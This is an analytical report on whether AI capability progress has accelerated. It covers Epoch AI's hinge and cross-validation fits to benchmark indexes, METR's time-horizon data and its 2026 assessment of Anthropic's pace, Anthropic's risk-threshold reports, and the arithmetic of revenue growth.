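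Both criteria compare only the statistical models an analyst supplies. Epoch AI did not test the hinge against a smooth exponential curve in this analysis, so the result is evidence that the trend bends rather than following a straight line, but it provides little evidence about the bend's shape.

### The uncertain date of the break

A similar analysis of METR's time horizon found a break at about the same time. In a forum post, an analyst fitted a straight line and a hinge to the logarithm of the horizon for the record-setting models, and the hinge had the better BIC. Its BIC was still clearly better when the analyst repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points.

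The break date was less stable. Across the reduced data sets, the median break fell in late April 2024 and the 95th percentile in the second week of May, but the 5th percentile was at the start of 2023. The distribution has a long tail toward earlier dates because METR's best horizon hardly moved for about a year after GPT-4, and a bend can fit almost anywhere along a flat stretch. These figures also understate the uncertainty, because when each sample leaves out only a fifth of the data, the results typically spread about half as widely as the true sampling error.

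For the ECI, Epoch AI's 90% interval is March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break and 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio. Epoch AI also fitted a hinge model to METR's data, which dates the change in growth rate to October 2024. This differs by about six months from the date in another analysis of the same data.

A single data entry can also change the estimated date of the break. The data used to fit the ECI hinge list one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. Epoch AI's later table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Moving the high score to September and refitting shifts the break from early April to about the beginning of May, with a slope ratio close to 2. The fit still shows an acceleration, but these data are too imprecise to date it to the month.

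### How soon could a test detect a doubling?

By 2026, researchers had nearly two years of data for studying the speed-up of 2024, but a warning system would have to detect a speed-up much sooner. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI simulated AI progress to measure how long it would take to notice a doubling of the pace.

In the simulation, the ability of AI models rises by 0.55 units a year, the rate in the real data, until the start of 2027, and twice as fast afterwards. Benchmark difficulty rises at the original rate throughout. One set-up has 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores from 5% to 95% count. The method estimates the models' abilities from the scores alone, fits a hinge to the record-setters, and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

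With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference, and an eightfold acceleration took about as long to detect as a twofold one.

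The method's main problem is false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Epoch AI's paper therefore recommends it only for flagging cases that deserve further investigation. The summary in Epoch AI's post says the method can "reliably detect" a twofold speed-up in two to three months but does not mention the false alarms. The fast detection and the false alarms are probably linked, since a method that noise easily triggers will also tend to report a real speed-up early.

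Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has recently doubled, and that the test always catches a real doubling. In 1,000 such cases, it would correctly report 100 accelerations and wrongly report 342 among the other 900, so a reported acceleration would have a 23% chance of being real. With the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, that chance would be 44%. Adding a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's would help more than a more sensitive threshold.

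On real data, the same method found a break in spring 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below Epoch AI's chosen threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the real speed-up. When Epoch AI added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

Epoch AI also tested a forecast made by extending the straight trend from the start of September 2024. It chose that date as a hard case because OpenAI released its first reasoning models later that month. The forecast would have been slightly too low over the following year, and the error would have been larger with the longer series.

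### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Epoch AI's April 2026 study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* made this kind of exercise systematic by comparing how well different curves predicted later models. It used a method called expanding-window cross-validation, in which an analyst fits a curve to the early part of a series, forecasts the rest, and records the errors. The analyst then adds the next observation to the early part and repeats the process until the data run out. A curve that bends to fit noise will closely match the points it was fitted to but forecast later ones badly.

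A flexible curve gains an advantage over a straight line only when there are enough points after the change to determine its shape, as a small invented series shows. Suppose seven half-yearly readings are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the gain per half-year doubles after the fourth. A straight line fitted to the first five readings predicts 5.8 for the sixth, which is 1.2 too low. A hinge, which is two straight lines joined at a bend, can match the first five exactly in more than one way. If it bends at the fourth reading, it correctly predicts 7, but if it bends halfway between the fourth and fifth, it predicts 8. Only the hinge that bends at the fourth matches all six readings exactly, and it correctly predicts 9 for the seventh, while a straight line fitted to the same six is again 1.2 too low.

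Epoch AI applied the method to four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath and a mock version of a high-school competition
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools

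It prepared each series in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third converted the records into daily values by carrying the latest record forward. The fourth did so by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, which stops a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

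The study then fitted eight curves to each version, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning and other models each have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break | BIC decides whether to include the break |
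| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | The rate rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate keeps rising, as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The value becomes infinite at date t₀ |

METR's horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, so the exponential curve in this list means double-exponential growth in minutes.

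The first forecasts started from January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured forecast errors for the next observation and for all observations within three, six, nine and twelve months. Before comparing the curves, it chose six months as the main forecast period because that was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough for the limited history available. It also checked whether removing one observation, or a tenth of a daily series, would change which curve performed best. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these checks joined the group of best performers.

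Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted these three best overall, but several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The straight line was best for WeirdML V2. These broad conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

Cross-validation is less likely to mislead than a comparison of past fits, but hindsight can still affect which curves are tested. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because no developer had released such a model. Epoch AI included that curve in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to lead the frontier. The three positive results also overlap, because the mathematics index and the ECI share tests. The time horizon adds the most independent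 support, since it uses separate tasks and human timings.

The negative result for WeirdML is also weak evidence. The index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and its first forecast starts after those models arrived. A break in September 2024 would therefore be hard to detect.

### A break in time or two kinds of model

With a hinge, frontier progress speeds up at one date for all types of model. With the reasoning split, non-reasoning models continue on their old line while reasoning models start higher and improve faster. In its September 2026 data, Epoch AI measured gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

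The two descriptions give almost the same forecast, so the choice between them matters mainly for explaining the speed-up. The hinge, extended to the start of 2027, reaches an ECI of about 172, and the reasoning line reaches 170, within a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

The best-fitting hinge bends in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, but this is poor evidence against the reasoning explanation. A hinge cannot jump, so if the true series jumps and then climbs faster, the hinge has to start bending beforehand to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, so a hinge made from them would bend seven months before the first reasoning model. A hinge fixed at o1-preview's release on September 12 fits less well than one in April, but the difference is small enough for chance to explain.

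Models released before o1-preview offer a more direct test. Ordinary models should already have been improving faster in the summer of 2024 if the pace changed that spring, but should have continued at their slower rate if only reasoning models changed the trend. The next table compares the record-setting ordinary models with the line Epoch AI fitted to them.

| Model | Release | ECI | Slow line | Difference |
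|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | +3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 129.2 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 129.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 130.5 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | 132.8 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.3 | 133.3 | +1.0 |
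| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 | 134.2 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, new version | February 2025 | 135.8 | 135.2 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 | +2.1 |

The differences start positive, turn negative and then become positive again, so a straight line fits ordinary models badly. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, ordinary models gained about 11 points a year, closer to the reasoning models' 14 than to 6. The four released between February and June 2024, before any reasoning model, improved at the same pace. This supports the view that a general speed-up began in early 2024.

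The support is limited. Those four models gained 3.5 points in total, while the 90% intervals for three of them are about six points wide. The start of the fast stretch is also easy to pick in hindsight because it follows a flat year. The slow line ends at GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. There are therefore no later data to test whether non-reasoning models stayed on that line.

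METR's data suggest the opposite. The next table uses the horizons on METR's original tasks, which Epoch AI reproduces. The last column projects the horizon forward from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 8.6 minutes, assuming it doubles every 207 days, the long-run rate.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Release | Measured horizon in minutes | Horizon at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | June 2024 | 19 | 18 |
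| o1-preview | Yes | September 2024 | 22 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | No | October 2024 | 30 | 28 |
| o1 | Yes | December 2024 | 39 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | February 2025 | 56 | 42 |
| o3 | Yes | April 2025 | 91 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | August 2025 | 137 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | November 2025 | 289 | 105 |

Through October 2024, the models stayed close to the old trend. They moved clearly above it only in 2025, when every record-setter was a reasoning model. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that the time-horizon trend broke in October 2024 better than the forum analyst's median estimate of April. But the first reasoning model, o1-preview, brought no jump on these tasks. It was slightly below the old trend, and a non-reasoning model overtook it six weeks later. The comparison also depends on its starting point. On METR's revised tasks, the same version of GPT-4 has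 a time horizon of 3.6 minutes, which would make the later rise look steeper.

The strongest evidence that reasoning had a separate effect comes from models released at about the same time. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while the best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. A change in trend that depends only on release date cannot explain a gap of more than seven points between models released within a week of each other. The most plausible explanation is that non-reasoning models began to improve faster in early 2024 and reasoning models added a further gain.

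A shared cause could explain both the speed-up and the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that its two groups, reasoning and ordinary models, are not cleanly separate, because within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning after the initial training, spent more computing power on each answer, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Some participants in the forum discussion suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on coding tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as an ordinary model. If so, the training method changed the trend before visible reasoning appeared. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to check this.

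### Mathematics, programming and everything else

The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, so they may not represent work that a computer cannot check. The speed-up may not even extend to all programming, since the trend stayed straight on WeirdML, an automatically scored coding test. Epoch AI proposes that recent training has concentrated on models that use tools and have many chances to correct themselves, while WeirdML allows neither. If so, the speed-up depends on the conditions under which developers train their models as well as on the subject. WeirdML also has a short history, so its data may simply have been insufficient to reveal a break.

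The speed-up might also reflect developers getting better only at the particular tests they advertise. To check this, Epoch AI took benchmarks created in 2024 or later and estimated each model's ability twice, once from tests whose results a leading developer had published and once from tests that no leading developer had reported. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap nearly as large. By late 2025, the frontier was roughly half a unit above its old trend, so a bias of 0.12 units would explain only about a quarter of the gain.

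That comparison can detect preparation for individual benchmarks, but not a general shift of effort towards the skills that most benchmarks test. To find out whether AI progress also sped up in other kinds of work, researchers would need long-running tests of that work. Epoch AI would like to add such tests.

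## Whether AI progress has sped up again since late 2025

Anthropic's models seem to have improved even faster since late 2025 than they did after progress sped up in 2024. The company reported the first sign in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. In November, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled. But nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the best public models across all developers have improved at a steady rate.

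### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Mythos Preview's abilities and safety tests, tracks the company's models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Anthropic compared the slope of the AECI trend before and after each of two possible breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Frontier models after the breakpoint |
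|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | Mythos Preview |

Moving the breakpoint ten weeks later, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, hardly affects the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. The later slope then depends on a single model, Mythos Preview, which came out on April 7, 61 days after Opus 4.6 (February 5). Because 61 days is a sixth of a year, converting the gain to a yearly rate multiplies it, and any error in it, by six. If Mythos Preview's score is two points too high, the later slope is 12 points a year too steep and the slope ratio is almost 0.8 too high. With the break at Opus 4.5, the same error adds about 4 points a year to the slope and 0.3 to the ratio.

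The choice of date also matters. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, only 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Annualizing from that date would multiply the gain by 19 instead of six. The comparison would be unfair unless Opus 4.6 were also dated from its first internal use.

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a line through Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6, but the company's next model, Opus 4.7, scored only 1 point above it. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead. Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier.

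These figures also reduce the steepest slope from 67.4 points a year to about 48. A gain of 5.8 points relative to the trend in 61 days is equivalent to about 35 points a year, which is added to the baseline rate of 13.6. The baseline is also lower than the earlier estimate of about 15.6 points a year. Dividing the 28.8 in the first row of the table by 13.6 would raise that ratio from 1.86 to 2.1, although a fair calculation would re-estimate both slopes together.

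In April 2026, a one-off jump was at least as plausible an explanation for Mythos Preview's unusually good performance as a lasting increase in the pace of research. The model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is much larger. If Anthropic spent unusually heavily on training it, the company may have brought forward gains that it would otherwise have made later. It could not increase its spending that sharply every few months. Opus 4.7, a cheaper Anthropic model, stayed near the earlier trend line, which fits this explanation.

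### Later estimates and the unreleased models

The estimated speed-up persisted as more models came out, whereas a one-off jump should have faded. Zvi reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September 2026 system card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in its card for Haiku 5.5. METR estimated it at 1.9 in November.

This sequence doesn't show that the pace kept rising, because each estimate is based on a different set of models and the first is only a lower limit. But the later figures are more reliable than those from April because they cover most of a year. Over a full year, a two-point error in the last score changes the slope between the first and last scores by only two points a year, and the ratio by about 0.14.

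According to Infobae, the unreleased models account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. These models also continued to improve faster than the earlier trend, which a single jump at Mythos Preview can't explain.

Including internal models can also make recent growth look too fast. If only the recent part of the series includes them, their lead over public models is counted as growth. A three-month lead, or about 3.5 points at the old pace, would add 0.25 to a slope ratio measured over one year, slightly more than the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. The Indian Express notes that METR also identified an older unreleased model, but it dates from 2022, before the period METR used as its baseline. Dating every model by the end of its training would largely remove the problem.

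### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
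- records of how efficiently Anthropic turned computing power into better models
- training compute in different areas of research
- staff numbers, and who had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much AI helped each team
- the amount of code that staff produced and the money they spent on AI agents

Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive. It also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and did so extensively. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. It acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

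McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a coherent reason to withhold the evidence, but it means outsiders can't check the most important steps. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

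METR published two estimates of the speed-up, which are close in size but measure different things.

| | Estimate | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI slope ratio | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) | Average growth in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | about 1.3 to 3 | Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks as of October 2026, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |

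The recent slope is an estimated 1.9 times the baseline slope. METR puts the same finding another way in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, saying that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The uncertainty interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, partly because the ratio divides by the baseline slope, which is also uncertain. If the true baseline were 20% steeper, the ratio would fall to 1.6, and if it were 20% shallower, the ratio would rise to 2.4.

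The interval is also based on a single method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Changing the method therefore barely raises the top of the range but lowers the bottom from 1.5 to 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on interviews, surveys and redacted data. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, but they disagreed among themselves and were less certain how far the speed-up extended to broad or loosely defined work. METR had considered a marked acceleration at Anthropic unlikely, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably to overcome both. Zvi reports that ryan_greenblatt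 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These low expectations make it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one.

METR found no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, which would mean its estimate was too low. If those rates keep rising, a single change of slope in October 2025 will be the wrong description of the trend, and a smooth upward curve may fit better.

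### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

METR warned that unusually slow growth at Anthropic before October 2025 may have inflated its ratio. Epoch AI's public scores as of September 1, 2026, give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. The table below shows the gain in the best score divided by the length of each period, starting with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024.

| Public models | Points a year, March 2024 to August 2025 | Points a year, September 2025 to August 2026 | Ratio |
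|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 |
| All developers | 15.7 | 12.5 | 0.8 |

Progress in Anthropic's public models sped up by a factor of 1.5, while the best public score from any developer rose slightly more slowly than before. Both results depend on the uncertain score of Claude Fable 5. Across that score's 90% interval, the ratio of new to old pace ranges from about 1.2 to 1.8 for Anthropic and from 0.6 to 1.0 for all developers. The all-developer result is consistent with steady progress, so it doesn't establish a slowdown.

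Anthropic fell behind the best public models during the first period. If it had kept up, its baseline would have been 15.7 points a year instead of 12.0, and its later rate of 18.0 points a year would have been a speed-up of only 15%. Most of the speed-up in Anthropic's public scores could therefore be the company catching up.

The choice of baseline may explain most of the gap between METR's figure of 1.9 and the 1.4 it obtained when it included other companies' models. The public frontier's baseline is 1.31 times as steep as Anthropic's, so the same correction divides 1.9 by 1.31, giving 1.45. The closeness to 1.4 is only suggestive, because METR used a different index and had unreleased models from Anthropic.

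According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for that gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would mean that its rivals' earlier lead came partly from tuning and that Anthropic's own series is the better guide. Tests that no developer had seen in advance could help decide between these explanations, if researchers ran them on the models of 2024 and 2025 as well as the newest ones.

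Catching up can't explain a company's fast improvement after it takes the lead. Claude Fable 5 had the highest public score in September's data, so Anthropic no longer had a gap to close. If Anthropic keeps improving at twice its old rate and releases the resulting models, the best public score will also rise faster.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

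A slope ratio compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, whereas AI's contribution compares the present pace with what it would be if researchers had no AI help. Only the slope ratio can be read directly from a chart. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without it would be 1.2, so AI is multiplying progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. But the pace without AI might have fallen below 1, because researchers had already found the easiest improvements. If it would have dropped to 0.8, AI is multiplying progress by 2.5.

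METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start to grow faster, and this is its firmest finding about causes. Training compute has grown rapidly for years, which helps explain why the old trend was steep, but steady growth can't explain why the trend became steeper. A general surge in compute is therefore an unlikely cause of the acceleration. Better training methods, better data or more effective researchers could still have raised the pace without help from AI.

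Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice their estimate for an earlier model, Mythos 5, a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

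A simple calculation shows how little a large gain on some tasks may add. Suppose AI speeds up half of a researcher's work by a factor of 12 and leaves the other half unchanged. The researcher's total speed rises by a factor of

1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85.

If AI had sped up the same half by a factor of six, overall speed would have risen by a factor of 1.71. Doubling the gain on the assisted half therefore raises overall speed by only 8%. The polls asked about overall productivity, but staff may well have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

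METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's staff survey had problems with sample size and with the detail and framing of its questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers of this kind are hard to get.

Records of completed work avoid the problem of self-assessment, but the amount of work completed may not reflect its value. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its software as they had from 2021 to 2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated under several standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and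 as concise as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

To see why the assumption matters, suppose research output is proportional to

(code)^(1/3) × (other work)^(2/3).

Eight times as much code then doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If AI agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. If code matters less than this formula assumes, the effect is smaller still. Greater research output also doesn't translate directly into faster growth on the AECI, because experiments still need computing power and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

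The timing weakens the claim that AI caused the whole speed-up, because a breakpoint in October 2025 comes before the time when METR believes AI became the main cause. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic went further in the Mythos Preview system card, attributing that model's gains over the old trend to factors other than AI-accelerated research, though it held its overall conclusion on automated research with less confidence than for any previous model. The two views are compatible if other advances started the acceleration and AI later sustained it, as METR's belief that AI's share has grown suggests.

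Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. Assistance alone could still double the pace. But METR's 80% depends on evidence that the public can't see and that METR itself found hard to interpret, so it is much less secure than the finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster.

### Public models and real work

The steady growth of the public ECI is the best evidence against a second speed-up across the field. Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year, does not need to be steeper to account for the gains since August 2025.

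The public index wouldn't show an acceleration confined to unreleased models or to a company still behind its rivals. The public data are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI progress as a whole had doubled in speed by the summer of 2026, but only weak evidence against the claim that Anthropic's progress had.

The benchmarks may also exaggerate progress in ordinary work. METR warns that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. According to Lee, such tests leave out that workplace tasks often depend on one another, that goals may shift during the work, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was any good. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google also suggest that benchmark gains don't fully carry over to real work, since time horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's chart implied.

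Naam's figures don't directly contradict METR's, because the two sets come from different companies and measure different kinds of work. OpenAI's progress on real tasks could have been slow while Anthropic's progress on benchmarks was fast. To test METR's conclusion, researchers would need the same kind of internal record from Anthropic for the years before and after October 2025. METR also reports contrary evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects. The evidence supports a faster pace on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, but it is too limited to quantify the change in other work.

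### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

To cross Anthropic's safety threshold, progress must run at twice the 2018–2024 pace for a year, so one good model isn't enough to show a crossing. METR's slope ratio of 1.9 covers the year from October 2025, which means Anthropic made about 1.9 years of progress at its earlier rate in that time. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above the threshold of 2.

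However, METR's comparison uses a different baseline from the policy's. METR's baseline falls almost entirely after the speed-up of April 2024, which multiplied the slope of the public index by about 1.85. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, their recent pace would be about 3.5 times (1.9 × 1.85) their pace before April 2024. This estimate is rough because it combines two different indexes and Epoch AI's series starts only in December 2021. But it shows that doubling the pace of 2018 to 2024 is a much easier target than doubling the pace of 2024 and 2025.

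According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair. No one can measure AI's contribution precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "less than two" implied more certainty than the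 estimate had.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who described the assessment as the work of her METR colleagues, concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

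On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would release its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the policy. Anthropic has since declared in its stock-market filing that the threshold has been met, but the filing doesn't include a new measurement of how much existing models have sped up research.

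## Revenue, users and prices

The stock-market filing in which Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met also contained its accounts. It gave the public its first full view of the company's finances, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue, user numbers and prices measure deployment, or how widely people use AI and what they pay for it. Dollars and users have agreed units, which avoids most of the argument about scales, but these measures have other problems. A total can combine companies that grow at different rates, survey questions can change, and the same price can buy more this year than last.

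### Totals that accelerate when their parts do not

Suppose two firms each grow at a constant rate. One starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while the other starts with 1 and multiplies it by ten every year.

| Year | First firm | Second firm | Total | Second firm's share | Total's growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9% | – |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% | 3.6 |
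| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 53% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 79% | 6.7 |

The growth factor for total revenue is the average of the two firms' growth factors, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year. In the first year that is (10/11) × 3 + (1/11) × 10, or about 3.6. By the start of the third year the second firm has more than half the revenue, so the average has risen to about 6.7.

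The same rule holds at every moment for smooth growth. If part i has a share sᵢ of the total and a growth rate gᵢ, the total grows at g = Σsᵢgᵢ. When every gᵢ is constant, the total's growth rate changes at the rate

g' = Σsᵢ(gᵢ − g)².

The right-hand side is the share-weighted variance of the parts' growth rates. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the parts grow equally fast. A sum of exponentials with different rates therefore always curves upward on a logarithmic scale. With two parts, the curve bends most sharply when they are equal in size. After that the bend fades, and the total's growth rate approaches that of the faster part without passing it.

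This acceleration is real for anyone who depends on the total, such as a supplier to both firms. But it doesn't show that either firm's growth sped up, and it has a built-in limit. To separate the two effects, an analyst can apply this year's growth factors to last year's shares. Any remaining change in the total's growth rate comes from the firms. The same check works for robotaxi rides summed across several cities.

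### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 8 times, annualised, in early 2026. Growth therefore rose from 1.7 doublings a year to 3. The total leaves out Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

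Todd attributes the faster growth in total revenue mostly to Anthropic's rising share, since OpenAI had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic by about 10. If OpenAI grows by a factor of 3.5 and Anthropic by 10, Anthropic must start the year with 18% of their combined revenue for the total to grow by a factor of 4.7, and with 69% for it to grow by a factor of 8. Anthropic had only just caught up with OpenAI when Todd wrote, so its share at the start of 2026 was below half, and the changing mix alone could not have raised the combined factor above about 6.8. At least one company's growth must therefore have sped up as well.

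Anthropic's accounts show that it did. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the yearly and half-yearly revenue below, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives the second-quarter figure of $11.56 billion. The figures for the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated by subtraction.

| Periods compared | Revenue, in $ millions | Growth factor | Annualised factor | Doublings a year |
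|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 41 to 386 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 3.2 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 386 to 4,585 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 1,163 to 16,286 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| First to second half of 2025 | 1,163 to 3,422 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3,422 to 16,286 | 4.8 | 23 | 4.5 |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 4,726 to 11,560 | 2.4 | 36 | 5.2 |

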